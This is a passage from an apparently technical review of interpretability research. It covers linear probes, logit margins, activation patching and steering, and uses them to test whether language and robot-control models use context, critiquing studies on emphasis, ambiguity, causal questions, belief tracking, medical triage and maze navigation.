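Her choice of scenes determines what a successful probe detects. If a partition appears only in the scenes labeled 0, the probe can succeed by detecting the partition. She can prevent this by adding scenes where the partition hides the small block and scenes where the speaker sits on the model's side of the table. The partition then appears under both labels, and only the speaker's line of sight distinguishes the two labels.

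### Why a successful probe is not enough

A model might encode where the speaker, the partition and the blocks are without combining these facts into what the speaker sees. A powerful enough probe could combine them itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) warned in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the model. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can do little more than compute a weighted sum of the activations.

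*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) gives a clear example of the problem. A fairly powerful classifier that takes in a whole sentence was trained to predict how strongly a reader had emphasized each word. It was right for 67.8% of words when its input was activations from Qwen3.8-27B, and for 66.6% when its input was a fixed list of random numbers for each word. The classifier had learned nearly everything from the labels, and the activations added about one percentage point.

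One safeguard is to train the same probe on meaningless labels. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) did this for a probe on questions about cause and effect by giving each cause-effect pair a random label. The probe trained on random labels was right 64% to 69% of the time on average, depending on the model. It beat chance because 13 of the 31 pairs appeared in both the training and test questions, so it could memorize their labels. The probe trained on the real labels was right at least 98% of the time, which memorizing pairs can't explain.

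The other classic limit, which Belinkov (2022) discusses in *Probing Classifiers*, is that a probe can show that a model encodes information but not whether the model uses it. A probe for the speaker's line of sight would be just as accurate whether or not the model used that information.

Researchers can learn a little more by testing the probe separately on the trials where the model chose wrongly. A probe that is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often on those trials. If so, missing information could still plausibly explain many of the errors.

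### Emphasis and beliefs

Emphasis helps convey what a speaker means, but readers of a written sentence have to infer where the emphasis falls. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used audiobooks in which software had assigned each word one of three levels of emphasis, based on its recorded pitch, loudness and length. The language models received only the text. These results are for Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested on Guo and colleagues' director task.

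| Method | Words labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| Give each word its most common label | 62.0% |
| Linear probe on the embedding layer, which has no context | 62.9% |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7% |
| Ask the model, without examples | 58.6% |
| Ask the model, with 500 examples | 62.0% |

The two probes had the same training data, so the 3.8-point difference between them reflects information that the model took from the rest of the sentence. The model's answers contained some of that information, although they did not beat the simple rule in the first row. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with words that readers emphasized in some sentences and not in others. Given one emphasized and one unemphasized occurrence of a word, the probe with context scored the emphasized one higher 69% of the time, compared with 52% for the probe without context. The model's own answers, with 500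 examples, did so 63% of the time.

A different understanding of "emphasis" could explain the rest. The labels record how one person read a sentence aloud, and two people reading the same text received the same label for only 63.8% of the words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the most likely explanation is that the prompted models were describing a sensible way to read the sentence. GPT-4o, for example, put the strongest emphasis on the last word in 81% of the sentences, while the readers did so in 32%. But asking Qwen a clearer question, which words would be the longest and loudest, did not improve its answers.

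Work on beliefs is closer to the director task. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, reported that linear probes could recover what different characters in a story believe. Testing such a probe requires stories in which a character's belief is false, because when the belief is true, the probe could succeed by detecting the fact itself. Similarly, a probe for what the speaker sees in the block scene must succeed when she and the model see different blocks. Even if a probe succeeds, only experiments that change the encoded belief can establish whether the model uses it.

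### Whether a question is ambiguous

Models rarely ask about the ambiguities they register. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions. Some were ambiguous, like "Who played Annie?", since several films have a character with that name. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but almost always answered directly when asked for an answer. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5% of the ambiguous questions at most.

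The 60% to 80% figure overstates how well the models detect ambiguity, because many of them also labeled a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that tends to answer "ambiguous" would get many of the ambiguous questions right without detecting anything. Researchers can avoid this problem with probes by testing them on equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions.

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes trained on the activations of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters separated ambiguous from clear questions with 91% to 97% accuracy. Most of the signal came from very few neurons (single positions in the list of activations). Probes restricted to one neuron in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and to three in Llama 3.1 8B, still reached 89% to 97%.

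However, the probes may have detected something simpler than ambiguity, such as question length. Each clear question was an ambiguous one with details added, for example "NBA" in a question about who won an award at an all-star game. Clear questions therefore tended to be longer, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues report no test with questions of equal length.

Their method could also have let the probes detect a question's length, because they averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the question. Suppose a neuron has a value of 100 at the first token and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 10 for a 10-token question and 5 for a 20-token question, so this neuron alone would separate short questions from long ones. The probes reached nearly full accuracy before the fifth layer, which is early for a model to have worked out that a question has several answers, but not early for it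 to represent a simpler property like length.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect behavior. For ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly, they pushed the neurons' activations toward values typical of questions that the models had declined to answer or asked to have clarified. The models then declined or asked for clarification in 12% to 52% of cases. Pushing every neuron in the layer raised this to between 54% and 93%. When the same few neurons were pushed the other way on questions the models had declined, the models answered directly in 17% to 56% of cases.

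These neurons clearly affect whether a model answers. It is less clear that they do so by signaling ambiguity, because the change made to their activations came from comparing questions the model declined with questions it answered, so it also reflects a general tendency to decline. In one example, Gemma responded to a question about Iraq's prime minister by saying it had no access to current information, which has nothing to do with ambiguity. A comparison with equally large changes to randomly chosen neurons would also have helped, since disrupting a model may be enough to change some of its answers.

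*FinInteract* (2026) reports that four Qwen models encode whether a financial question is ambiguous, mainly in their later layers. The comparison was again between a short question and the same question with context added. A further probe on the two larger models recovered which type of ambiguity a question had, a result that the added text explains less easily. *FinInteract* leaves tests of how this encoding affects the models' behavior to future work.

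*AmbiSteer* (2026) compared vision-language models' activations for replies that acknowledge an ambiguity and replies that settle on one interpretation. In the layers chosen for intervention, a simple probe distinguished the two with at least 99.2% accuracy. The replies were options labeled A and B, and a control found that the letters did not explain the difference. But the probe detects the kind of reply, which a model could encode without representing the question as ambiguous.

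### Comparing the probe, the logit margin and the answer

A probe can find information that affects the scores behind a model's answers but doesn't show up in the answers themselves. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested for this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* by comparing a probe, the logit margin and the answer on the same problems. For each problem, a model read some premises and a conclusion and had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion followed in 600 problems, and in another 600 a single change, such as swapping two of the things mentioned, had made it false.

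The language model Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 problems, so it was right half the time. But a linear probe on its activations had a 0.964 probability of ranking a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen false one, on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. Ranking conclusions by the margin between the model's own scores for YES and NO gave a probability of 0.887. Guessing would give 0.5.

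The model answers YES whenever its margin in favor of YES is above zero, so the margin can rank conclusions this well even when every answer is YES. If the margin were 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for a false one (invented numbers), the model would favor YES more strongly for the valid conclusion but answer YES to both. In Qwen3-0.6B, all 1,200 margins were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it.

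Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81.0%. Villuri and colleagues chose the threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Setting the threshold at the median margin, so that half of the answers were YES, worked equally well.

A model computes its margin much as a linear probe computes a score. It multiplies the activations at the end of its last layer by a list of weights and adds up the results. Unlike a probe, it uses weights fixed by the model's own training and a threshold that is always zero. Villuri and colleagues call these weights the readout direction. If a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe can distinguish three cases.

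| Case | Probe | Logit margin | What could correct the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is in the wrong place | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| The output direction misses the verdict | High | Near chance | Reading or changing the activations |
| There is no verdict that a linear probe can find | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

When the threshold is misplaced, the model's scores for YES and NO reflect whether the conclusion is valid, but a general preference for YES outweighs the difference. When the output direction misses the model's judgment of validity, that judgment is present in the activations but does not affect the scores. Probe accuracy near chance suggests that the model never formed this judgment, although a linear probe can also miss information encoded in a more complicated format.

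Qwen3-0.6B's results mostly fit a misplaced threshold. The probe did somewhat better than the margin, so the output direction also did not capture part of the verdict. This shortfall almost disappeared in larger models.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Correct answers, written freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
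| Correct answers, only YES or NO possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Correct answers after moving the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Qwen3-8B did worse than the 4B model when writing freely because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Those replies failed to follow the required format, so they are not evidence about the model's logic. The probe was right 95% of the time overall but only 63% of the time on the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong, so it also missed the right verdict for many of that model's errors.

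Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect on Qwen3-0.6B as moving the threshold. They brought the average margin to almost exactly zero and raised accuracy to 82%, but barely changed how well the margin ranked conclusions. Judging by the answers alone, the examples might have seemed to teach the model to check an argument. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, higher than any threshold could, so the reasoning probably did more than shift the threshold.

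The probe may have partly measured how plausible a conclusion sounds. A probe still scored 0.817 without the premises, even though nobody can judge whether a conclusion follows from missing premises. The premises mattered most for false conclusions that only swapped the roles of two things, where plausibility was no help. For these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

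Villuri and colleagues removed plausibility entirely in a task about an ant that moves around a grid. The model had to judge whether the ant ended at a given position, and every wrong position was the correct one for another path. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. For paths of four to six moves, the probe scored 0.581 and the margin 0.538, so there was almost no verdict to recover. For paths of two or three moves, the scores were 0.704 and 0.587. This larger gap is the study's best example of a verdict that the output direction only partly captures, though the verdict was weak.

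### What the comparison implies for unused context

Many claims that a model represents information but doesn't use it rest on cases where a probe decodes the information accurately but the model answers wrongly. Villuri and colleagues' results make this pattern much weaker evidence, because a misplaced threshold also produces it. The pattern would also appear in the earlier block scene, where the speaker's view changed the large block's lead but not the model's choice. To claim that the speaker's view played no part, researchers would also need to report the logit margin.

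Misplaced thresholds don't explain why Qwen did worse than the probe on emphasis. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recalibrated Qwen's scores for the three levels of emphasis, its accuracy rose only from 62.0% to 62.3%.

But Villuri and colleagues tested models with at most eight billion parameters on logic and maze problems. None of the problems included a speaker with her own viewpoint or an instruction whose meaning depended on context. Applying the comparison to the director task would require two changes.

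The margin can be informative only if the right answer varies across scenes. If the partition hides the largest block from the speaker in every scene, the medium block is always right, and a threshold that always favors the medium block would score 100%. The speaker needs to see the largest block in some scenes, so that the margin should favor that block in those scenes and the medium block in the others.

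The researchers would also need a second probe, for the block that the speaker means. Villuri and colleagues' probe recovers the verdict itself, but a probe for what the speaker sees recovers only one of the facts that the model needs for its choice. The model must still apply that fact to the word "largest". If the probe for the speaker's view were accurate but the margin were at chance, the model might have failed to apply the fact, or it might have identified the right block without that result reaching the output. The second probe could help distinguish these cases.

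### When the answer format matters

Changing the threshold can't correct a margin that ranks the answers backward. Qwen3-4B's margin did this when the model had to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. In one order of the options, the margin scored 0.03, so a conclusion that followed almost always got a lower value than one that didn't. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model distinguished the two kinds of conclusion but reversed what the letters stood for.

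Ding and Zhang argue that the answer format can hide what a model encodes about causes. They used 80 questions about stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, a probe trained only on stories that agree with common sense recovered the answer supported by the story at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own Yes or No answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, did not do consistently better.

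Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy depended heavily on the answer format. It was right 26% of the time when it had to answer Yes or No to whether one thing caused the other, 71% when it chose between two arrows, and 99% when it chose between options A and B, which each described one causal direction. Ding and Zhang conclude that the model encodes the right direction but fails when it has to express that direction in an ordinary answer.

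The lettered format needs a control because the right answer in the detailed comparison of formats was always "Yes" or "A", so a model that simply preferred "A" would have scored 100%. In another test, option A was "Yes, c causes e" and option B was "No, c does not cause e", where c and e stand for the cause and the effect. A was again always the right answer, but Qwen2.5-7B chose it less than 40% of the time. A general preference for A therefore can't explain the 99%, though the usual check would be to swap the two options.

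The models may also have interpreted the question differently. "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" can be about the story or about the real world, and a choice between two arrows may make the first reading more likely. Qwen2.5-72B answered 69% of the plain questions correctly, but only 24% when the question asked about a "real" cause. This drop would fit an explanation in which the word "real" led the model to answer from its knowledge of the world instead of the story.

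The 96.9% is also weaker evidence than it seems that the models encoded the right answer. The probe learned from pairs of questions about opposite directions, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether cancer causes smoking, so its label is partly confounded with the format of the question, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge. A probe trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on other wordings, and sometimes did no better than chance.

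They rely instead on controlled questions that separate a direct cause from a shared cause or a mere correlation. On these questions, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B was right every time, but so were the model's Yes and No answers. The best evidence that a model encodes causal direction therefore comes from questions the model already answered correctly.

Some of the gap on the original 80 questions could come from a misplaced threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B answered Yes to all 80, much as Qwen3-0.6B did with the logic problems. The natural next test would be how well the Yes–No margin ranks the questions, which Ding and Zhang don't report. They tried to recalibrate the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, but they describe the result as an artifact of the fitting method.

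They also used activation patching on the 42 questions Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly. They replaced the activations at the last token with those from a question the model answered correctly, usually one with the same causal structure. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, compared with 13 when the activations came from a randomly chosen question. Adding only the average difference in activations between the two sets of questions corrected 8.

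The experiment replaced activations at the model's last layer. After that layer, the model only converts the activations into scores, so they already largely determine whether the next word will be Yes or No. The model may therefore have repeated its answer to the other question, which would count as a correction whenever both questions had the same right answer. Patching an earlier layer, where the activations don't yet largely determine the answer, would better test whether the model uses the causal direction that the probe recovered.

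## Changing activations to test whether context is used

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read from its activations, researchers have to change those activations. They usually do this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another.

### Patching the block scene

Two versions of the block scene differ only in where the partition stands. It hides the large block from the speaker in the first version and hides nothing in the second. The speaker asks for "the largest block" in both, so a model that follows her view moves the medium block in the first scene and the large block in the second.

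The researcher runs the model on the first scene and saves its activations. She then runs it on the second scene, but at one layer she replaces the activations of one or more tokens with the saved ones. The later layers run as usual. If the model now moves the medium block, the copied activations must carry information that differs between the scenes and affects the choice. She can repeat this for each layer and token to find where that information is.

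The logit margin reveals effects too small to change which block the model moves. In the earlier example, the large block's lead was 4 when the speaker saw it and 1 when she didn't. If the patch lowers the lead from 4 to 1.6, it accounts for (4 − 1.6)/(4 − 1), or 80%, of the difference between the scenes, even though the model still moves the large block.

If the lead is 4 in both scenes, patching can reveal little, because replacing every activation is equivalent to running the model on the other scene, where the lead is the same. The speaker's view then has no net effect on the choice, although it could have opposite effects that cancel out.

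A changed choice doesn't show that the patch carried the speaker's view, because the two scenes also differ in where the partition is and, for a model that chooses correctly, in the answer. As in Ding and Zhang's experiment, activations from a late layer may just carry over the answer.

To test whether the copied activations carry the speaker's view or only the model's answer, the researcher can change the request in the first scene to "move the smallest block", so that the model moves the small block. If the activations carry only this answer, the patched model should also move the small block. If they carry the speaker's view, the patched model should combine it with the request for the largest block and move the medium one, which it moved in neither original run.

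### Why a patch can fail

A patch may have no effect because it comes too late. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. In one pair, both prompts listed "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but one asked for the value of "glyph" and the other asked for the value of "fruit". They copied the activations at the word that differed from one prompt to the other in three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters.

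Copying the activations at the word "glyph" often switched the answer in the early layers, but almost never did after a certain layer. The instruction still determined the answer, though the later layers no longer took it from that word. In the largest model, copying the activations at the last token of the prompt began to switch the answer shortly after this point, but less often. Copying only the activations at "glyph" in the late layers would therefore have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that the model ignored the instruction.

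A patch can also fail because the model stores the information in several places. It might encode the speaker's view both where it processes the partition and where it processes the request, so changing one copy leaves the other intact. The edit may also be too small, for example if it changes only one component of an encoding spread over many.

If a patch changes the model's choice, the researcher needs controls to check that it didn't simply disrupt the model. She can copy activations from a scene where the speaker sees the same blocks but the table has a different color. She can also insert random numbers of the same overall size, or put the right activations at a token where they shouldn't matter. None of these should reliably make the model choose the medium block. As a control, Pola and Balasubramanian patched words that were identical in both prompts, and this never switched the answer.

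### When one character can see another

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used such interventions to trace how a model works out what a story character believes. In each story, two characters each change the state of an object, for example by filling a container with a drink, and may not know what the other has done. The researchers then ask the model what one of the characters believes about an object.

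Prakash and colleagues found that the model marks characters, objects and states by their order in the story. It stores the markers for a character and an object together with the state they belong to. When a question mentions that character and object, the model uses their markers to find the marker of the matching state, which it then uses to retrieve the word for the state. The researchers call this kind of retrieval a "lookback".

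When the story specifies whether one character can see the other, the model also forms a marker for the relation between the observer and the observed character. It uses this marker to retrieve information about what the observed character did, and updates the observer's beliefs accordingly.

This is good evidence that a model can use information about who sees whom. The test also resembles the first half of the director task, where the listener must work out what the director knows. But here the model is told who can see whom and is asked directly about a belief. It could use visibility to answer a question about beliefs and still not apply it when someone asks for the largest block.

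### The same patch under two orderings

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) tested whether the same kind of patch leads to different answers in different contexts. They gave models a made-up order of the weekdays, told them the normal order did not apply, and asked which day came after a given day.

Suppose the made-up order puts Friday after Monday. The question in the prompt is about Thursday, and the researchers replace the activations at "Thursday" with those for "Monday". A model that uses the made-up order should now answer "Friday", while one that uses the ordinary order should answer "Tuesday".

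Gemma-31B followed the made-up order every time, for 42 pairs of days in each of two such orders. When the prompt gave the ordinary order instead, the patched model always named the ordinary next day. The answer that fit the other order came up about one time in seven, as expected by chance. Patching in random numbers of the same size also produced the target answer only at chance. Patching in the right activations at the wrong word had the same result, except in the earliest layers.

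Context therefore determined what the model did with the day it read. David and Fomin conclude that the model computes the next day from the order in the prompt instead of looking it up in a fixed store. But the patch doesn't show when the model does this, because the activations for "Monday" came from a run with the same order in the prompt and may already have included the fact that Friday comes next. Copying "Monday" from a run with the ordinary week into one with the made-up order would test this. If the model still answered "Friday", it must have worked out the next day after the patch.

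The results were this clean only in the larger models, Gemma-12B, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B. In models with two to nine billion parameters, the patch worked only in early layers, and sometimes under only one of the two orders. Some small models still encoded a rough version of the made-up order. A model can apparently encode a context without being able to use it reliably. A failure in a small model may not occur in a larger one of the same family.

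The large models also had trouble applying the encoded order more than once before giving an answer. Gemma-31B always named the next day correctly, but when asked about days one to six steps ahead, it got only 57% of answers right without reasoning. When it worked through the order one step at a time, it got all of them right. Qwen-27B improved from 44% to 99%.

### Ambiguous words and ambiguous examples

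A word with two meanings is a simpler case of ambiguity, because the surrounding words usually settle it. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) swapped the activations at a word between two sentences that used it in different senses. They compared the ten most likely next tokens after the swap with those from the sentence that supplied the activations. This table gives the average overlap for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank".

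| Layers patched | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 34% | 28–34% | 23–24% |
| Middle | 77–79% | 73–78% | 66–69% |
| Late | 96–97% | 95–96% | 95% |

The middle row is more informative than the last row, because its predictions mostly followed the patch even though many later layers still had access to the original context. The last row does show that late activations determine the output, as Scott and colleagues say, but this is unsurprising because few layers remain after a late patch.

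In one of this experiment's example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", swapping the activations at "bank" would change nothing. The words that settle the meaning come after "bank", and these models process text from left to right, so their activations at "bank" are identical in the two sentences. Pairs whose context comes before the ambiguous word don't have this problem.

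The study also measured how similar a word's activations were in its two senses. In all three models, the activations differed most in the middle layers and became more alike in later layers, while the predictions for the next word moved further apart. Similar activations for two contexts therefore don't show that a model has dropped the distinction between them. In the block scene, a small difference in the later layers between the activations for "she sees it" and "she does not" could still determine which block the model moves.

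In a prompt made up of examples, one example can clarify another that is ambiguous. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemma-2 2B ten pairs of verbs in the present and past tense and asked it to complete another pair. Seven pairs used verbs like "put", which has the same form in both tenses, so they fit two tasks equally well, forming the past tense and copying the word. Only the other three showed which task was meant.

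The full model was right 95% of the time. Bakalova and colleagues then limited the flow of information between parts of the prompt by replacing what one part received from another with information from a prompt of random words. When each example could pass information to the final position but not to other examples, accuracy fell to 56%, and the model mostly copied the verb. Restoring a larger set of connections between the examples raised accuracy to 89.9%.

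Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the model uses clear examples to interpret ambiguous ones. They replaced the information passed from the ambiguous examples to the final position with information from prompts containing only one kind of example. This had little effect. The same replacement for the clear examples sharply reduced accuracy, even when the new information came from a prompt in which every example was clear.

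The model therefore seems to encode clear examples differently when they appear alongside ambiguous ones, and it uses this difference to choose the right task. This is a fairly subtle use of context for a two-billion-parameter model. But the ambiguity is about which task the examples illustrate, and there is no speaker with a view of her own. Scott and colleagues also leave open whether their findings extend to ambiguity about which object a speaker means.

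### Separating a poor belief from a poor choice

The same patching methods can fail to change what a model does, which some researchers take as evidence of a gap between knowledge and action. Okcu and colleagues studied such a gap in gpt-oss-20b. The model had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole maze and chose one of four directions.

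They measured the gap by comparing the chosen move with the best move given the model's belief. The belief is a set of probabilities q(s), which probes read from the activations, for each possible state s of the maze. Each state also has a value to the model. If g(s, a) is the value of the state that action a leads to from s, the expected value of the action is

V(a) = Σ q(s) × g(s, a).

The belief–action gap, R, is the expected value that the model loses by not taking the best action under its belief:

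R = (highest V of any action) − V(chosen action).

The value of perfect information, I, is what the model could gain by learning the true state before it chose:

I = Σ q(s) × (highest g in state s) − (highest V of any action).

Together, R and I make up the expected regret, which is how much worse the chosen action is, on average, than the best action for each state.

Suppose a model in the block scene assigns a probability of 0.8 that the speaker does not see the large block and 0.2 that she does. Moving the block she means is worth 1, and moving any other block is worth 0.

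| Action | She does not see the large block (0.8) | She sees it (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the medium block | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Move the large block | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Learn what she sees, then choose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the model moves the large block, R is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and I is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the expected regret is 0.8. If it moves the medium block, R is 0 and I is still 0.2. A model with no information about what she sees would assign a probability of 0.5 to each block, so R would be 0 and I would be 0.5 whichever block it moved. A high R therefore suggests that the model failed to act on its belief, while a high I suggests that its belief was too uncertain.

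Okcu and colleagues calculated both quantities for 3,194 decisions, once for the move the model had to make immediately and once for the move it made after reasoning.

| Average | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fit the decoded belief better, although the belief had become less precise. On states the probes had not seen in training, the most likely decoded position was within one step of the true one in 95.5% of cases before reasoning and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning made the model act more consistently without giving it a more precise representation of the maze. Reasoning may also have moved that representation to tokens the probes did not read, since they used only the last three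 before the answer.

A more serious problem is that Okcu and colleagues had to infer the values gpt-oss-20b assigns to states from its moves, by finding the values that made those moves most probable. On new states, the resulting value model predicted only 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%.

This weak fit directly affects R. When the belief is certain and correct, R is zero if the value model predicts the move and normally above zero if it doesn't. Much of the gap could therefore reflect poor estimates of what the model values. Reasoning may also appear to reduce the gap partly because the value model is better at predicting moves made after reasoning.

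In the director task, the measure could fail to detect the problem. If a model always moved the largest block in its own view, the values inferred from its choices would favor that block, and R would be close to zero. The researchers would need to set the values themselves, as in the example above. Even then, a high R could mean either that the model failed to apply the speaker's view or that it interpreted the request differently.

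Some other evidence does not depend on these values. In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall even though it correctly said the wall was there when asked separately. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted its reasoning at many points to see which move it preferred and to ask six questions about the maze. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one of the six answers became right or wrong at the same time in only 14 of those cases.

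In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct, so errors about those six facts can't explain these changes. But the questions covered only nearby walls, the key and the door, so the model could have represented all of that correctly and still miscalculated the route to the goal.

### Steering with text and with activations

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's preferred move directly, by altering either the text of its reasoning or its activations. They altered the text in two ways. One was to pair the description of one maze position with reasoning the model had written for another, and the other was to add a sentence recommending the model's second choice. The table shows how often the intended move became the model's preferred move.

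| Change | Intended move preferred |
|---|---|
| First 90% of the reasoning for another decision | 68.9% |
| One sentence recommending the second choice | 62.5% to 100% |
| Activations pushed toward a particular move | 3.6% |
| Activations pushed in a random direction | 3.6% |
| A small component of the activations copied from another run | 0% |
| All activations at one layer, for up to 12 tokens, copied from another run | 20.8% |

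The sentence worked every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and least often when that probability was close to 1. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the model was clearly using the content of its reasoning text.

The activation edits did not target the model's belief about the maze, so they can't show whether the model used that belief, even though the results look like a failure to use encoded information. Okcu and colleagues chose the tokens for these edits because a classifier could predict from them how strongly the model favored any one move over the rest. The strength of that preference doesn't indicate which move the model favored or where it represented itself in the maze.

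The comparison with text was also uneven. A typical decision involved about 1,480 tokens of reasoning, and swapping the text changed the activations at every layer for all the tokens it replaced. The activation edits changed at most 12 tokens at one layer, and the rest of the reasoning still supported the original move. Redirecting a fifth of the choices by copying activations at so few tokens is therefore a substantial effect.

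### Hazards that a probe finds and a model misses

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing activations could correct a model's mistakes in medical triage. The test used 400 short patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B pointed out the hazard in 65 of those 144 (45.1%). A linear probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the ranking probability that Villuri and colleagues also reported for their probes.

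Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. But a badly placed threshold for raising an alarm could also produce such a difference, because only the 45.1% figure depends on that threshold.

Qwen and the classifier can be compared more fairly at the same false-alarm rate. Qwen wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases, or 15.6%. At that rate, a classifier with an AUROC of 98.2% must detect at least 88% of the hazards, because detecting fewer would bring its AUROC below 98.2%. A large gap between the two therefore remains after accounting for the threshold.

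Part of this gap arose because the scoring program searched the model's replies for keywords and missed some warnings, for example when the model recommended contacting the patient's doctor instead of telling the patient to call. With a better program, the detection rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%. The probe would still be at least 15 points ahead, assuming the new program found at least as many false alarms.

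The probe's 98.2% AUROC may also partly reflect differences in writing style, because Basu and colleagues trained and tested it on two kinds of cases together. A physician wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and 132 of those contained a hazard. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of those contained one. A classifier that could only tell the two kinds apart would have an AUROC of about 83%.

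They then tried four kinds of edit, three on Qwen and one on Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computations through thousands of named concepts that users can turn up or down. The table counts the hazards that the model missed before the edit but pointed out after it, and those it pointed out before the edit but missed after it.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
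| Steerling: hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 hazard-related features turned up | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 22, strong | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 23, weak | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 23, strongest | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept edits did no better than random changes. The features in the third row are components of the activations, extracted by a second network called a sparse autoencoder. More than 3,600 features were associated with hazards, but turning up the top 20 had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. Turning up random features had no effect either, so the edit may have been too weak.

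The strong shifts helped. The strongest corrected almost a quarter of the missed hazards and lost few of those already caught. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random shift of the same strength. At half that strength, a random shift corrected three hazards and lost nine, while the intended shift had a net gain of ten, so the direction of the shift probably mattered.

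Basu and colleagues calculated these shifts from the difference between hazards that Qwen had pointed out and hazards that it had missed, whereas the probe used the difference between hazardous and harmless cases. The two directions overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.50 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so the shifts did not test the information that the probe had found. A more direct test would move the activations of a harmless case along the probe's own direction until the probe classified it as hazardous, and then check whether Qwen pointed out a hazard.

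## Robot-control models that encode an instruction and follow the scene

Robot-control models may follow the scene and neglect the words of an instruction, which is the opposite of the mistake in the director task. For example, a robot trained to put a can of soup in a basket may pick up the soup again when someone asks for the butter.

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually build them by further training a vision-language model on recordings of a robot doing tasks. In π0.5, made by Physical Intelligence, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the resulting activations to produce a short sequence of movements. Each movement consists of seven numbers, three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

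The instructions in these studies are mostly unambiguous. For example, "the butter" fits one object, and the model needs the scene only to find it. The studies therefore test how a model combines an instruction with a scene, but not whether it uses the scene to resolve an ambiguous instruction.

### Taking the instruction away

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested five vision-language-action models, mainly on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. In LIBERO's Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so the image alone doesn't determine the task. In its Object suite, the robot puts a grocery item in a basket, and each scene has its own usual task. The table shows how often the models completed the task with the correct instruction and with an empty one.

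| Model | Object, correct | Object, empty | Goal, correct | Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
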